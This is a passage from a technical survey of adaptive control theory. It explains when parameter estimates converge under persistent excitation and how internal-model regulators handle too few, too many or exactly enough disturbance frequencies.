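The integral is hard to check in advance because the regressor consists of signals inside the control loop, which depend on the estimates. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) instead puts the condition on an external signal, $r(t)$. The paper studies *model reference* adaptive control, in which $r(t)$ drives a chosen reference model and the controller adjusts $N$ parameters to make the plant's output follow the model's.

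Their criterion is based on the number of spectral lines in $r$. A constant has one line, at frequency zero. A sinusoid of frequency $\nu$ has two, at $\nu$ and $-\nu$, because it is a sum of the complex exponentials $\exp(i\nu t)$ and $\exp(-i\nu t)$. Provided that $r$ has well-defined long-run averages, the parameter error converges to zero exponentially if and only if the spectrum of $r$ contains at least $N$ distinct frequencies. A signal with a continuous spectrum, such as noise, meets this condition for any $N$.

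Informally, the count comes from matching the loop to the reference model at each frequency in $r$. If the estimates settle, the loop is then a linear system, and its response to a sinusoid is a sinusoid of the same frequency, whose amplitude and phase depend on the estimates. The tracking error is zero only if both match those of the reference model. Each sinusoid in $r$ therefore imposes two equations on the estimates, and a constant imposes one. If there are only $k<N$ lines, the estimates converge to a set of dimension $N-k$, but not necessarily to a single point in it. This set contains every parameter vector for which the loop matches the model at the frequencies in $r$. The strength of the lines affects how fast the estimates approach the set, but not the set itself.

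Boyd and Sastry illustrate this with two parameters. The plant has the transfer function $2/(s+1)$, the reference model has $3/(s+3)$, and the control law is $u=c_0r+d_0y$. This makes the closed loop

$$\frac{2c_0}{s+1-2d_0},$$

which equals the model when $c_0=1.5$ and $d_0=-1$. With the constant reference $r=2$, only the response at frequency zero matters, and the loop matches the model there whenever $c_0+d_0=0.5$. Starting from zero, the estimates went to 0.85 and $-0.35$. From a start at $-0.75$ and 0.75 they went to 1.25 and $-0.75$. Both end points lie on the line, and neither is correct. When Boyd and Sastry used $r=4\sin1.5t$ instead, which has two lines, the estimates converged to 1.5 and $-1$.

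They remark that identification fails only for very special references, but that these unfortunately include the "analytical favourites", constants and single cosines. They add that in regulator service, where the reference is constant, a controller of this type can only be expected to find the right set. Output regulation has the same limitation whenever few sinusoids act, because its signals consist entirely of spectral lines.

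When the input acts less directly on the plant, the scheme has one more parameter. No reference signal, however rich, guarantees that this parameter converges, because the signal that multiplies it tends to zero as adaptation proceeds. Boyd and Sastry call the parameter inconsequential for the same reason.

The proof of convergence to a set requires only that the parameter error becomes perpendicular to the regressor and that the updates slow down. Boyd and Sastry consider these properties nearly universal in adaptive systems, and the adaptive internal model has both. When one sinusoid acts, the two filter states of the canonical form are a sine and a cosine, so the perpendicularity condition gives different lines at different times, and two of these lines determine the two weights.

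The polynomial $s^4+as^2+b$ looks like a counterexample. It has two unknown coefficients, and yet $\sin2t$, with its two lines, left them ambiguous. The explanation is that the polynomial contains only even powers. Allow odd powers as well, with coefficients $c_3$ and $c_1$, and substitute $s=i\omega$. The real and imaginary parts give one equation each:

$$\omega^4-a\,\omega^2+b=0,\qquad c_1-c_3\,\omega^2=0 .$$

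This is the general case, in which each sinusoid gives two constraints on the four unknowns. Leaving out the odd powers removes two unknowns, but it also reduces the second equation to $0=0$, so each sinusoid gives only one useful constraint. Either way, two sinusoids are needed to determine the polynomial.

In *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, Oveissi and Goel (2026) illustrate the same count in discrete time with a third-order system that has six unknown coefficients and so requires three sinusoids. When they used only two and estimated the coefficients by recursive least squares, which refits the model to all the data at each step, the parameter error levelled off above zero. In recursive least squares, the error in predicting the next output tends to zero whether or not the regressor is persistently exciting, so a small prediction error does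 not show that the coefficients are correct.

This matters for the usual remedy, which is to add a probing signal to the input. Probing disturbs the output, so one would like to stop when the estimates are right. Earlier schemes reduced the probing as the tracking and prediction errors fell, and had to keep a minimum amplitude for safety. Oveissi and Goel tie the amplitude to the estimator's covariance matrix instead, which measures how much uncertainty the data have left. If $p_k$ is its largest eigenvalue at step $k$, the amplitude of the added noise is

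$$\sigma_k=\sigma_0\left(\frac{p_k}{p_0}\right)^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1 .$$

With an exponent below one, the noise decays more slowly than the uncertainty. A proof shows that, with probability one, both go to zero and the estimates converge to the true values. In the example with six coefficients, the decaying noise (with $\sigma_0=0.5$ and $\beta=0.8$) compensated for the missing sinusoid.

### Minimal internal models

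Liu and colleagues turned the count of lines into a theorem about regulators. Write the ideal input as a sum of complex exponentials,

$$u^*(t)=\sum_{l=1}^{s}C_l\,\exp(i\hat\omega_l t),$$

where the $\hat\omega_l$ are the distinct frequencies, positive and negative, that can occur in it, and the coefficients $C_l$ depend on the exosystem's initial state and on the plant. The internal model is *minimal* if it has exactly $s$ dimensions, which means two for each sinusoid and one for a constant. The theorem assumes that the regulator already achieves asymptotic regulation and that the exosystem's signal is periodic, the latter mainly to simplify the proof. If the internal model is minimal and none of the $C_l$ is zero, the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

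The proof comes down to counting the roots of a polynomial. After transients, and up to a change of coordinates, the regressor consists of $u^*$ and its first $s-1$ derivatives. If some direction $c$ received no excitation, then

$$c_1u^*+c_2\dot u^*+\dots+c_s\frac{d^{\,s-1}u^*}{dt^{\,s-1}}=0$$

at all times. Differentiating an exponential multiplies it by $i\hat\omega_l$, so every exponential with a nonzero coefficient requires

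$$c_1+c_2(i\hat\omega_l)+\dots+c_s(i\hat\omega_l)^{s-1}=0 .$$

The left side is a polynomial of degree at most $s-1$ with $s$ distinct roots, so it must be the zero polynomial. Every direction is therefore excited, and because the signals are periodic, each is excited by at least a fixed amount in every period.

Liu and colleagues call both conditions indispensable. If the internal model has more than $s$ dimensions, the polynomial may have degree $s$ or higher, and a nonzero polynomial can then vanish at all $s$ frequencies. If the model is minimal but one coefficient $C_l$ is zero, the polynomial needs to vanish at no more than $s-1$ frequencies, which a nonzero polynomial of degree $s-1$ can do. In both cases, at least one direction is not excited. The estimates are then no longer guaranteed to reach the true values, though they may still do so from some starting points, as they did from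 $(2,2)$ for the two steady forces.

The designer controls only one of these conditions, the minimality of the internal model, which is judged against everything the exosystem *could* produce. Whether all the amplitudes are nonzero depends on the exosystem's initial state. For example, a model with frequencies 2 and 3 is minimal for an exosystem with those frequencies, but its estimates can stay wrong for as long as the oscillator at 3 has zero amplitude.

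The example in the same paper shows that the relevant frequencies are those of the ideal input, which need not be those of the exosystem. The central equation of the plant is

$$\dot y=z_2-a_1y-a_3y^3+b\,\xi ,$$

where $z_2$ is a stable hidden state and the control input reaches $\xi$ through a simple lag. The output $y$ has to follow a sinusoid of unknown frequency $\sigma$. To keep the error at zero, $\xi$ must cancel the cubic term, and

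$$\sin^3\sigma t=\tfrac34\sin\sigma t-\tfrac14\sin3\sigma t .$$

A single frequency in the exosystem thus becomes two in the signal that the internal model must generate. Its polynomial is

$$(x^2+\sigma^2)(x^2+9\sigma^2)=x^4+10\sigma^2x^2+9\sigma^4 ,$$

and the minimal internal model has four dimensions, twice as many as the exosystem. Liu and colleagues check that both amplitudes are nonzero whenever the reference is, so the theorem applies. In their simulation with $\sigma=0.2$, four weights that start at zero reach 1.766, 1.569, 0.062 and $-0.392$ after 1,500 seconds, or about 48 periods of the reference. These are the true values.

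Here the plant's nonlinearity provides excitation that the exosystem lacks. Without the cubic term, only the frequency $\sigma$ would remain, and its two spectral lines would not be enough to determine the four weights.

### Allowing for more frequencies than occur

The designer has to fix the size of the internal model before knowing how rich the signal will be. If the model is too small, the design of Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2010) leaves a bounded error, which the designer can make as small as desired through a gain but cannot remove. If the model is too large, the error still goes to zero. A designer who cares about regulation but is unsure of the number of frequencies will therefore choose a model that may be too large, and so give up the guarantee of identification. For example, if the model allows for five frequencies and only two occur, the signal leaves six independent combinations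 of the model's ten coefficients undetermined.

One solution is to estimate the number of frequencies from the data. Li and Weiss do this with a Fourier analysis over successive blocks of time, each twice as long as the one before. In each block, the estimator selects the peaks above a threshold, which falls from block to block slowly enough that noise eventually stops producing false peaks. With probability one, the estimated number of frequencies is correct from some block onwards. The method requires a known frequency band to search, but it does not require an upper bound on the number of frequencies or knowledge of the noise level. An oscillator is not counted if its signal cancels before reaching the measurement.

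Designs without an adaptation rule can still require persistent excitation. Wang, Guay and Braatz (2026), in *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation*, replace the adjustable weights with a fixed nonlinear function of the filter's states. They still assume that every component of the steady-state signal has nonzero amplitude, because otherwise an equation that defines the function loses rank. This is a real restriction if the exosystem may start in any state, including those where some oscillators have zero amplitude, although they describe it as mild.

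### Estimators that store past data

Persistent excitation requires information in every window of time because the basic adaptation rule uses only the present regressor. If the draught in the example of two steady forces comes from a fan that someone switches off after ten seconds, the regressor is $(1,1)$ before that and $(1,0)$ afterwards. From a parameter error of $(3,1)$, the basic rule reaches about $(1,-1)$ while the fan runs. It then corrects the first estimate but leaves the second unchanged, because its regressor component is now zero, so the error ends near $(0,-1)$. The data still determine both forces, since the first ten seconds give their sum and the time after that gives the force from the tilt.

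An estimator with a memory can use this. Let $y=\phi^T\theta$ be the signal that carries information about the parameters. On the machine table it equals $u-v-\dot v$, and passing both sides through the same filter avoids differentiating $v$. The estimator accumulates

$$M(t)=\int_0^t e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}\phi\,\phi^Td\tau,\qquad Y(t)=\int_0^t e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}\phi\,y\,d\tau ,$$

where $\mu>0$ sets how fast old data lose weight. Because $y=\phi^T\theta$, it follows that $Y=M\theta$, and therefore

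$$M\hat\theta-Y=M\tilde\theta .$$

Everything on the left is available to the controller. Once $M$ is invertible, the controller can calculate the parameter error, which the Lyapunov design had to treat as unmeasurable. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) proves that $M$ is invertible exactly when the regressor has excited every direction at some time since the start. In the fan example, without forgetting, the determinant of $M$ is ten times the number of seconds since the fan stopped.

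The condition that remains is *interval excitation*, also called finite excitation. It requires the inequality that defines persistent excitation to hold on only one time window instead of all of them, but the regressor must still excite every direction within that window. Any method that gets the parameters from the data alone needs this condition. *Three High Performance Global Tracking Composite Adaptive Controllers* (2026) quotes the lemma that a linear regression is identifiable if and only if its regressor is interval exciting. A memory can preserve information about an oscillator that ran and then stopped, but not about one that has never run.

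Several families of estimators work on this principle. *Concurrent learning*, which *Estimation of Unknown Parameters in Presence of Perturbations and Noises* (2026) attributes to Chowdhary, stores selected past samples and uses them in every update alongside the current one. *Adaptive Observer of Nonlinear One-Sided Lipschitz Systems Using Estimated State Regressors* (2026) extends the method to plants whose state must be estimated, as is usual under error feedback. The parameter estimates converge exponentially if the stored data are clean. If the data contain disturbances or state-estimation errors, the theorem guarantees only that the parameter error ends up within some bound.

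*Dynamic regressor extension and mixing* filters the regression to obtain as many equations as there are parameters, then combines these into one equation per parameter, $\Delta\,\theta_i=Y_i$, where $\Delta$ is the determinant of the filtered regressors. Each estimate then follows the one-parameter formula above with $\Delta$ in place of $\phi$. The error never grows, and it converges to zero if and only if the integral of $\Delta^2$ diverges. *Persistent Excitation is Unnecessary for On-line Exponential Parameter Estimation* (Korotina, Romero and colleagues, 2021) builds on this method to obtain exponential convergence without persistent excitation.

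Saoud, Johnson and Sanfelice (2026), in *Robust Hybrid Finite Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation*, reach the exact value in a finite time $\delta$ that the designer chooses. The idea is easiest to see with one parameter. The gradient estimator multiplies its error by the factor $p=\exp(-\gamma\int_0^\delta\phi^2d\tau)$, and $p$ is known because the regressor is. From $\hat\theta(\delta)-\theta=p\,(\hat\theta(0)-\theta)$ one can solve for the unknown:

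$$\theta=\frac{\hat\theta(\delta)-p\,\hat\theta(0)}{1-p}.$$

If the estimate has moved from 1 to 0.8 and $p$ is one half, the true value is 0.6. For several parameters, $p$ becomes a matrix. With suitable gains, excitation in every direction during the first $\delta$ seconds makes the corresponding equation solvable.

This holds for constant parameters. If the parameters jump, Saoud and colleagues have to assume persistent excitation again. Their estimator then finds each new value within $2\delta$ after the jump, as long as the jumps are more than $2\delta$ apart. Data from before a jump describe the old parameters, so a regulator whose exosystem may change cannot rely on a single informative interval.

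Memory also helps with noise. Yao and Zhang compare how uneven the excitation can become before estimates from noisy data stop converging. They measure this by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum\phi\phi^T$, summed over all data so far. The ratio stays bounded if the regressor is bounded and persistently exciting. Least squares, which keeps a summary of all past data, converges even when the ratio grows almost as fast as $r$, the total energy of the regressors. Lai and Wei showed in 1982 that any growth slower than $r/\log r$ is slow enough. The stochastic gradient algorithm, which uses each sample once, needs the ratio to grow much more slowly. Chen and Guo had proved convergence for ratios up to the order of $(\log r)^{1/3}$ and had shown that it can fail for powers of $\log r$ with exponents above 1. Yao and Zhang prove convergence for every exponent below 1, which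 leaves only the exponent 1 open in a conjecture from 1986.

When some directions are never excited, an estimator can still identify them. The algorithm of Cao and colleagues computes the excited subspace while it runs, and without noise the error within that subspace converges to zero exponentially. For the regressor $(\sin t,-\sin t)$, it determines the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ but not the sum. Several estimators whose excited subspaces complement each other can recover all the parameters by exchanging their estimates.

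## Regulator designs that need correct identification and designs that do not

The Lyapunov designs use their estimates only in the sum $\phi^T\hat\theta$, so estimation errors that leave this sum unchanged do not affect them. Other regulators calculate their gains from the estimated frequencies, so a wrong frequency can lead to unsuitable gains even if it belongs to an oscillator at rest. Whether a designer can avoid calculating gains this way depends mainly on whether the plant is minimum phase.

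### Plants that are not minimum phase

Return to the plant with a hidden state,

$$\dot z=az+e,\qquad \dot e=z+u+d ,$$

and let $d$ be a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$. The measurements give the sum $z+d$, which equals $\dot e-u$, but not the two terms separately. If $a$ is negative, this does little harm, because $z$ dies out by itself once $e$ is small. If $a$ is positive, the controller has to bring $z$ back to zero, and it can only do so by moving $e$ away from zero in proportion to $z$. It therefore has to separate $z$ from $d$.

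Since $\dot z-az=e$, one can eliminate $z$:

$$s=\ddot e-\dot u-a(\dot e-u)-e=\dot d-a\,d .$$

The middle expression contains only measured signals and their derivatives, which filters can approximate. For negative $a$, solving $\dot d=ad+s$ forward in time gives $d$ after a transient, whatever its frequency. For positive $a$, any initial error in $d$ would grow exponentially. The only bounded solution is

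$$d(t)=-\int_t^\infty \exp(-a(\tau-t))\,s(\tau)\,d\tau ,$$

which depends on future values of $s$. The controller has to predict them, and for that it needs a model of the signal. If it has the frequency, the prediction reduces to

$$d=-\frac{\dot s+a\,s}{\omega^2+a^2}.$$

With $a=1$ and $\omega=2$, a controller that assumed a frequency of 3 would find only half of the disturbance and attribute the other half to the hidden state.

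A similar problem affects the adaptation rule. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design*, consider a stable plant with transfer function $P(s)$ and a sinusoidal disturbance of known frequency. The controller estimates the disturbance's amplitude and phase. The usual rule updates the estimates in proportion to the error times the regressor, and it works at every adaptation gain if the plant is *strictly positive real*, a property that implies minimum phase. For other stable plants, the designer needs to know the sign of the real or the imaginary part of $P(i\omega)$ and has to keep the gain low.

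The plant $P(s)=(1-s)/(s+1)^2$ is not minimum phase. The real part of $P(i\omega)$ is $(1-3\omega^2)/(1+\omega^2)^2$, which changes sign at $\omega\approx0.58$. At low gain, a rule that moves the estimates to their true values at $\omega=0.5$ moves them away at $\omega=1$, so a designer who does not know the frequency cannot choose the rule's sign. Strong error feedback would remove this difficulty on a minimum-phase plant, but here it destabilises the loop when its gain exceeds 2.

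These examples explain why designers identify the exosystem first on such plants, but they concern only the active frequencies and do not prove that every regulator must do so.

### Designs that identify first

*Output regulation for linear systems via adaptive internal model* (Marino and Tomei, 2003) uses an adaptive observer to estimate the exosystem. Its estimates converge exponentially if the designer knows the exact number of frequencies and all of them are active. The 2005 regulator needs neither condition, but Marino and Tomei pointed out in *Adaptive Regulator for Uncertain Linear Minimum Phase Systems with Unknown Undermodeled Exosystems* (2008) that it is restricted to minimum-phase plants. Melis, Bin and Marconi point out in *Adaptive Output Regulation for Multivariable Linear Systems via Slow Identifiers* (2019) that designs with adaptive observers can handle an uncertain exosystem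 but require perfect knowledge of the plant.

Delli Priscoli and colleagues relax the minimum-phase condition for nonlinear plants. The hidden state need not come to rest when the error is zero, as long as it stays bounded and approaches a compact set exponentially. In their example,

$$\dot z_1=z_2,\qquad \dot z_2=-\sigma z_1-(z_1^2-1)z_2-w_1+e,\qquad \dot e=-\mu z_1+u ,$$

where $w_1$ is a sinusoid of unknown frequency. With $e$ at zero, the hidden state is a van der Pol oscillator, which moves away from its equilibrium and keeps oscillating. The ideal input is $\mu z_1$. It has infinitely many harmonics, so no finite set of linear oscillators can generate it, and the internal model is instead a nonlinear system with four states. Its unknown coefficients depend on $\sigma$, $\mu$ and the frequency, and an adaptive observer estimates them.

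Their assumption (v) serves as a persistent excitation condition. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the regressor along a motion on which the error is zero and the filters have settled. The assumption requires that if a constant vector $c$ satisfies $c^T\gamma(t)=0$ at all times, then $c=0$. It does not need to specify a minimum level of excitation, because the limiting motions all lie in a compact set. But it must hold on every one of these motions, so for a linear exosystem and a minimal internal model it excludes initial states in which an oscillator has zero amplitude.

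The proof first studies the loop with the error held at zero. On any limiting motion, the parameter error is constant and perpendicular to the regressor, so by assumption (v) it is zero. The estimates therefore converge to the true values, and the convergence is exponential near those values. Delli Priscoli and colleagues then add the feedback $-ke$ and show that a large enough $k$ brings the error to zero. This step relies on the exponential convergence, which makes the rest of the loop robust to a small nonzero $e$. The proof thus uses excitation as a stability condition. Without it, the parameter error could settle at any of a set of values and the proof would fail, although regulation might still succeed.

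Melis and colleagues instead separate identification from stabilisation. Their plants are linear, may have several inputs and outputs, and need not be minimum phase. Consider a stable loop with a mistuned internal model. Its signals still settle to the exosystem's frequencies, so even the wrong model's states carry information about the right one. If the exosystem has dimension $n$ and the internal model has the states $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_{n+1}$, each the derivative of the one before, then after transients

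$$\eta_{n+1}=\theta_1\eta_1+\dots+\theta_n\eta_n ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the exosystem's true coefficients up to sign. An identifier fits them by least squares, giving old data less weight. A separate stabiliser keeps the loop stable for every value in a chosen set of coefficients, from which the designer has removed those that would put a model frequency where the plant blocks it.

All signals stay bounded whether or not the estimates are correct. The error tends to zero if the true coefficients lie in the chosen set, the states $\eta_i$ are persistently exciting and the identifier is slow enough. Excitation matters because the identifier computes $\hat\theta=R^\dagger v$, where $R$ accumulates products of the states, $v$ accumulates their products with $\eta_{n+1}$, and $R^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse. For a diagonal $R$ with entries $1$ and $\varepsilon$, the second entry of $R^\dagger$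 is $1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the entry is zero when $\varepsilon=0$. With weak excitation, a small transient can therefore cause a large change in the estimate. The determinant of $R$ measures the excitation, so the controller can monitor it while running.

They simulate the regulator on a plant with a hidden state that obeys $\dot x=3x$ when both errors are zero, so high-gain error feedback alone would fail. The exosystem produces a constant and sinusoids of frequencies 1 and 3, all active. Its characteristic polynomial is $s^5+10s^3+9s$, and the identifier has to find all five unknown coefficients, including the three that are zero.

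### Identifying only the active frequencies

A silent oscillator is a problem for these designs because it leaves some coefficients undetermined. One remedy is to reduce the estimator's order to match the number of sinusoids active in the signal. Marino and colleagues do this for known linear plants that need not be minimum phase, given only upper bounds on the numbers of frequencies. A filter accumulates a matrix from the measured signal, and in the long run the determinant of its leading $i\times i$ block stays away from zero only if at least $i$ sinusoids are active. The determinants therefore indicate how many frequencies are active. The observer then drives the surplus coefficients to zero, whereas an over-dimensioned Lyapunov design would leave them at arbitrary values. The remaining estimates and the regulation error converge exponentially.

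Their problem gives another reason to identify the frequencies. The sensor adds its own sinusoids $\delta$, so it measures $y=e+\delta$ instead of the error $e$. A controller that brought the measurement to zero would leave an error of $-\delta$. The controller has to cancel the sinusoids that act on the plant and ignore those from the sensor, and it can distinguish them only by frequency. Marino and colleagues therefore assume that the sensor's frequencies lie in known bands that contain none of the frequencies acting on the plant. If a frequency estimate falls in the wrong band, the controller cancels the wrong signal.

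Li and Weiss identify the active frequencies in the presence of noise. Their plant must be linear and known and must not block the exosystem's frequencies, but it need not be stable or minimum phase. An observer predicts the measured error from the plant model and the applied input. Subtracting this prediction from the measurement cancels the effect of the applied input and leaves a harmonic signal at the active frequencies, plus noise and a decaying transient. The controller's actions therefore do not disturb the identification.

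To cancel $q$ active frequencies, the controller sends this difference through a chain of stable filters, normally $2q+1$ of them. It weights their outputs so that the steady-state regulation error is zero at each identified frequency and at frequency zero. The weights lie outside the stabilising loop, so the loop is stable for any fixed weights, even those calculated from wrong frequencies. The design also limits the size of the weights, because inaccurate estimates can produce large ones that amplify noise. Early mistakes in identification then reduce accuracy but do not make the signals grow without bound. All of this requires exact plant matrices, because otherwise the applied input would not cancel.

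With probability one, the frequency errors eventually shrink faster than the reciprocal of the length of the data block. The mean of the tracking error tends to zero, provided the limit on the weights is high enough to allow the ideal ones, and the mean-square error tends to that of a regulator given the right frequencies from the start. Without noise, the tracking error itself tends to zero. Li and Weiss prove exponential convergence for known frequencies but only asymptotic convergence for the adaptive regulator. Because the estimator estimates only active frequencies, this design regulates without a complete model of the exosystem, even on a plant that is not minimum phase.

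### Too many, too few and exactly enough frequencies

For minimum-phase plants, the designer can skip identification and ask how well the regulator works when its model is the wrong size. Marino and Tomei's 2008 regulator has an adaptive internal model with $\bar m$ frequencies for an exosystem with $m$ frequencies. The plant's coefficients are also unknown but lie within known bounds. In *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation*, Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) treat the same question for nonlinear plants with a controller that does not estimate any frequencies.

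| Size of the model | Marino and Tomei: regulation error | Isidori and colleagues: regulation error |
|---|---|---|
| Too few frequencies | Falls exponentially to a bound set by the omitted sinusoids | Stays within a bound that a higher gain reduces |
| Exactly the active ones | Tends to zero exponentially | Tends to zero exponentially |
| Too many | Tends to zero, with no guaranteed rate | Tends to zero exponentially |

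The exponential rates in the last column require the plant's hidden state to converge exponentially as well, which it does on linear minimum-phase plants.

The results in the middle column follow from one error equation. Let $r(t)$ be the sum of the sinusoids that the model leaves out. In the simplest case,

$$\beta\dot e=-ke+\mu^T\tilde\theta-r+\dots ,$$

where $\beta$ is an unknown positive constant of the plant and the dots stand for terms that the feedback dominates. When the model has exactly the right size, $r$ is zero and the regressor is persistently exciting, so the regulation error and the parameter error both vanish exponentially. When the model is too large, $r$ is still zero but the excitation is gone, and the proof falls back on Barbalat's lemma, which gives convergence without a rate.

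When the model is too small, the ideal input contains more sinusoids than are needed to excite all the parameters, but the estimates have no correct value to reach because no model with $\bar m$ frequencies can generate that input. The remaining error is at most a constant times the number of omitted sinusoids and the sum of their amplitudes. Marino and Tomei test a two-frequency controller in all three cases, with three sinusoids acting for the first 50 seconds, two until 100 seconds, and one after that. The sinusoid that stops first has an amplitude of 0.2, while the others have an amplitude of 1. According to Isidori and colleagues, Marino and Tomei's 2011 regulator also leaves a bounded error when its model is too small.

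The theorem gives no convergence rate when the model is too large, but convergence may still be fast in practice. If the regressor in the two error equations of the machine table consists of a fixed set of sinusoids, the part of the parameter error in the excited directions decays exponentially, and $e$ decays with it. The rest of the parameter error stays constant. The theorem must also cover the filters and the unknown plant, and the proof establishes no rate for these.

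The controller of Isidori and colleagues gets exponential convergence by removing the adjustable coefficients. The ideal input's derivatives and the coefficients $c$ of its differential equation satisfy the linear system $\ell=-A\,c$. The controller solves this system for $c$ at every instant, rather than estimating $c$ gradually as an adaptive design would, and substitutes the solution into the formula for the next derivative, which gives $\ell^TA^{-1}\ell$.

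For one sinusoid, let $\xi_0,\dots,\xi_3$ be the controller's versions of the ideal input and its first three derivatives. Each is the derivative of the one before, and the last obeys

$$\dot\xi_3=\frac{\xi_2^3-2\xi_1\xi_2\xi_3+\xi_0\xi_3^2}{\xi_0\xi_2-\xi_1^2},$$

with a correction proportional to the regulation error added to each equation. No frequency appears in this formula. If $\xi_0=\sin\omega t$, the numerator is $-\omega^6\sin\omega t$ and the denominator is $-\omega^2$, so the quotient is $\omega^4\sin\omega t$, the correct fourth derivative for every $\omega$.

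In general the model has $4m$ states for up to $m$ sinusoids. If fewer are active, $A$ is singular, and the controller uses the largest leading block whose determinant exceeds a preset threshold. This selects one of the indistinguishable solutions, and the choice does no harm because they all predict the same next derivative. The threshold requires a known minimum strength for the active sinusoids, so each oscillator must either be inactive or meet that minimum. If more than $m$ sinusoids are active, the design requires the extra ones to be weak enough.

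Another drawback is that the correction terms contain powers of a high gain $g$, up to $g^{4m}$, which is $10^8$ for $m=2$ and $g=10$. Isidori and colleagues simulated this case on a van der Pol oscillator with extra cubic terms. With the reference $\sin t+\sin3t$, the ideal input contained more frequencies than the model could reproduce, and the tracking error was on the order of $10^{-4}$. With $\sin t$ alone, the cubic terms produced the frequencies 1 and 3, which the model could reproduce, and the error went to zero. The error also went to zero near the end of the run, when the reference was zero and no frequency was active.

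### Plants that change with time

In all these designs except that of Delli Priscoli and colleagues, the ideal input is a finite sum of constants and sinusoids. If the plant itself changes with time, even a constant reference can require a more complicated input. Zha and Zhang give the example

$$\dot y=-y+(2+\mu+\sin t)\,u,\qquad e=y-w ,$$

where $w$ is constant and $\mu$ is an unknown constant between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The ideal input is $u^*=w/(2+\mu+\sin t)$. It contains infinitely many harmonics, and their relative strengths depend on $\mu$. Still, it satisfies a short equation:

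$$(2+\mu+\sin t)\,\dot u^*+\cos t\;u^*=0 .$$

Dividing by the leading coefficient, the usual next step, would put $\mu$ in a denominator, where it no longer multiplies a known function of time, so linear adaptation would not apply. Zha and Zhang prove that no equation of any order with leading coefficient one can avoid this problem for the whole family of inputs if its other coefficients must be finite sums of unknown constants times known functions. They therefore keep the leading coefficient, and the controller uses its estimate of $\mu$ in both the numerator and the denominator of the readout.

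Their theorem on exact regulation without persistent excitation assumes that the plant's hidden state is exponentially stable, that the sign of the input's effect is known, and that the unknown constants lie in a known bounded set. It does not guarantee a rate of convergence. If the equation for the ideal input holds only approximately, the controller stops adapting whenever the error is inside a small band, and the error ends up within that band. A more accurate equation narrows the band without requiring a higher feedback gain.

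One way to construct such an approximation is to pick several possible values of the unknown constants and calculate the equation's coefficients for each. The parameters that the controller estimates are then the weights of a mixture of these known equations. A set of weights that fits well exists, but the weights are not physical constants of the plant or the exosystem.

### A correct parameter or a correct signal generator

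A controller "has a model of the disturbance" can mean either that one of its parameters equals a physical constant or that some part of it can generate the ideal input. The over-dimensioned adaptive models can generate the ideal input without correct parameters. A controller can also have a correct parameter and be unable to generate the ideal input. For the plant with a cubic term, the reference had frequency $\sigma$ but the ideal input contained both $\sigma$ and $3\sigma$, so an internal model with a single oscillator at exactly $\sigma$ cannot generate that input, even though its frequency matches the exosystem's.

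The regulators of Delli Priscoli et al. and Melis et al. achieve both asymptotic regulation and correct identification once their excitation conditions hold. The estimator of Li and Weiss eventually gives a correct value for every active frequency and no value for the silent ones. An over-dimensioned Lyapunov design gives values for both active and silent frequencies, and the values alone are not enough to tell which are meaningless.

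A correct generator can also be hard to find in the controller. The filters of Li and Weiss are all stable, so none of them can sustain an oscillation. But Li and Weiss prove that the whole controller, when it uses the correct frequencies, has modes at exactly those frequencies, with at least one copy for each error signal. The oscillation arises because the controller feeds its own input back through the observer.

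In the controller of Isidori and colleagues, the frequency information is in the relation between the moving states, not in a constant or a slowly changing estimate. When one sinusoid is active and the error has vanished, $-\xi_2/\xi_0$ equals $\omega^2$ whenever $\xi_0$ is not zero, so someone who had the equations and recorded the states could calculate the frequency. The same equations generate a sinusoid of any other frequency from a different initial state.

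A controller with neither a correct parameter nor a correct generator generally cannot bring the error to zero, but it can make the error small. Zha and Zhang point out that when the input acts directly on the rate of change of the error, high-gain feedback achieves any desired accuracy on their plants, even if the internal model does not reproduce the ideal input or is absent. On the machine table under a constant force $d$, the feedback $u=-999\,e$ leaves a velocity of $d/1000$. If the sensor cannot resolve this velocity, its reading would be the same as with a controller that has an integrator.

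## What a wrong estimate costs when conditions change

A wrong estimate is harmless as long as it doesn't affect the ideal input, but a new disturbance, sensor noise or a neglected lag in the plant can change that.

### A new sinusoid

Suppose the force $\sin 2t$ acts on the machine table, and the regulator has settled on an internal model with frequencies 2 and 1. The filter's characteristic polynomial is $(s+1)^4$ and the feedback gain is 2. A second force, $\sin 3t$, then starts to act on the table.

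If an engineer has frozen the estimates, the controller is a linear system, and the transfer function from force to error is

$$\frac{p(s)}{(s+1)\,p(s)+2(s+1)^4},\qquad p(s)=(s^2+4)(s^2+1).$$

Since $p(2i)=0$, the regulator still cancels the old force completely. But $p(3i)=40$, so the table shakes at frequency 3 with an amplitude of $\tfrac13$ for as long as the new force lasts. This amplitude is 41% larger than the same feedback would leave with no internal model. A frozen model with frequencies 2 and 4 would leave an amplitude of 0.12, and one with frequencies 2 and 3 would leave no vibration. Under $\sin 2t$ alone, all three models give zero error.

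If the controller is still adapting, the new error moves the estimates. With both frequencies active, adaptation can stop only at $a=13$ and $b=36$, so the error rises and then decays. The error at frequency 3 first pushes $(a,b)$ in the direction $(9,-1)$, away from the line of values that cancel $\sin 2t$, which has direction $(1,4)$. The table therefore also shakes at frequency 2 until both coefficients are right.

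The Lyapunov function gives the total cost of this relearning. In the two error equations of the machine table, $\dot V=-ke^2$, and $V$ now falls to zero because the regressor is persistently exciting. If the error is zero at the moment of the switch, then

$$\int_0^\infty e^2\,dt=\frac{|\tilde\theta(0)|^2}{2gk},$$

where $\tilde\theta(0)$ is the distance of the old estimates from the new correct values. For frequencies 2 and 1 its square is 1,088. For frequencies 2 and 2.83 it is 17, so relearning costs 64 times less. For the frozen regulator, the same integral grows without limit.

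Freezing the estimates removes the rule that would correct them, and earlier performance does not indicate whether they will suit a future signal. This applies to any system that stops learning before conditions change, such as a neural network with fixed weights.

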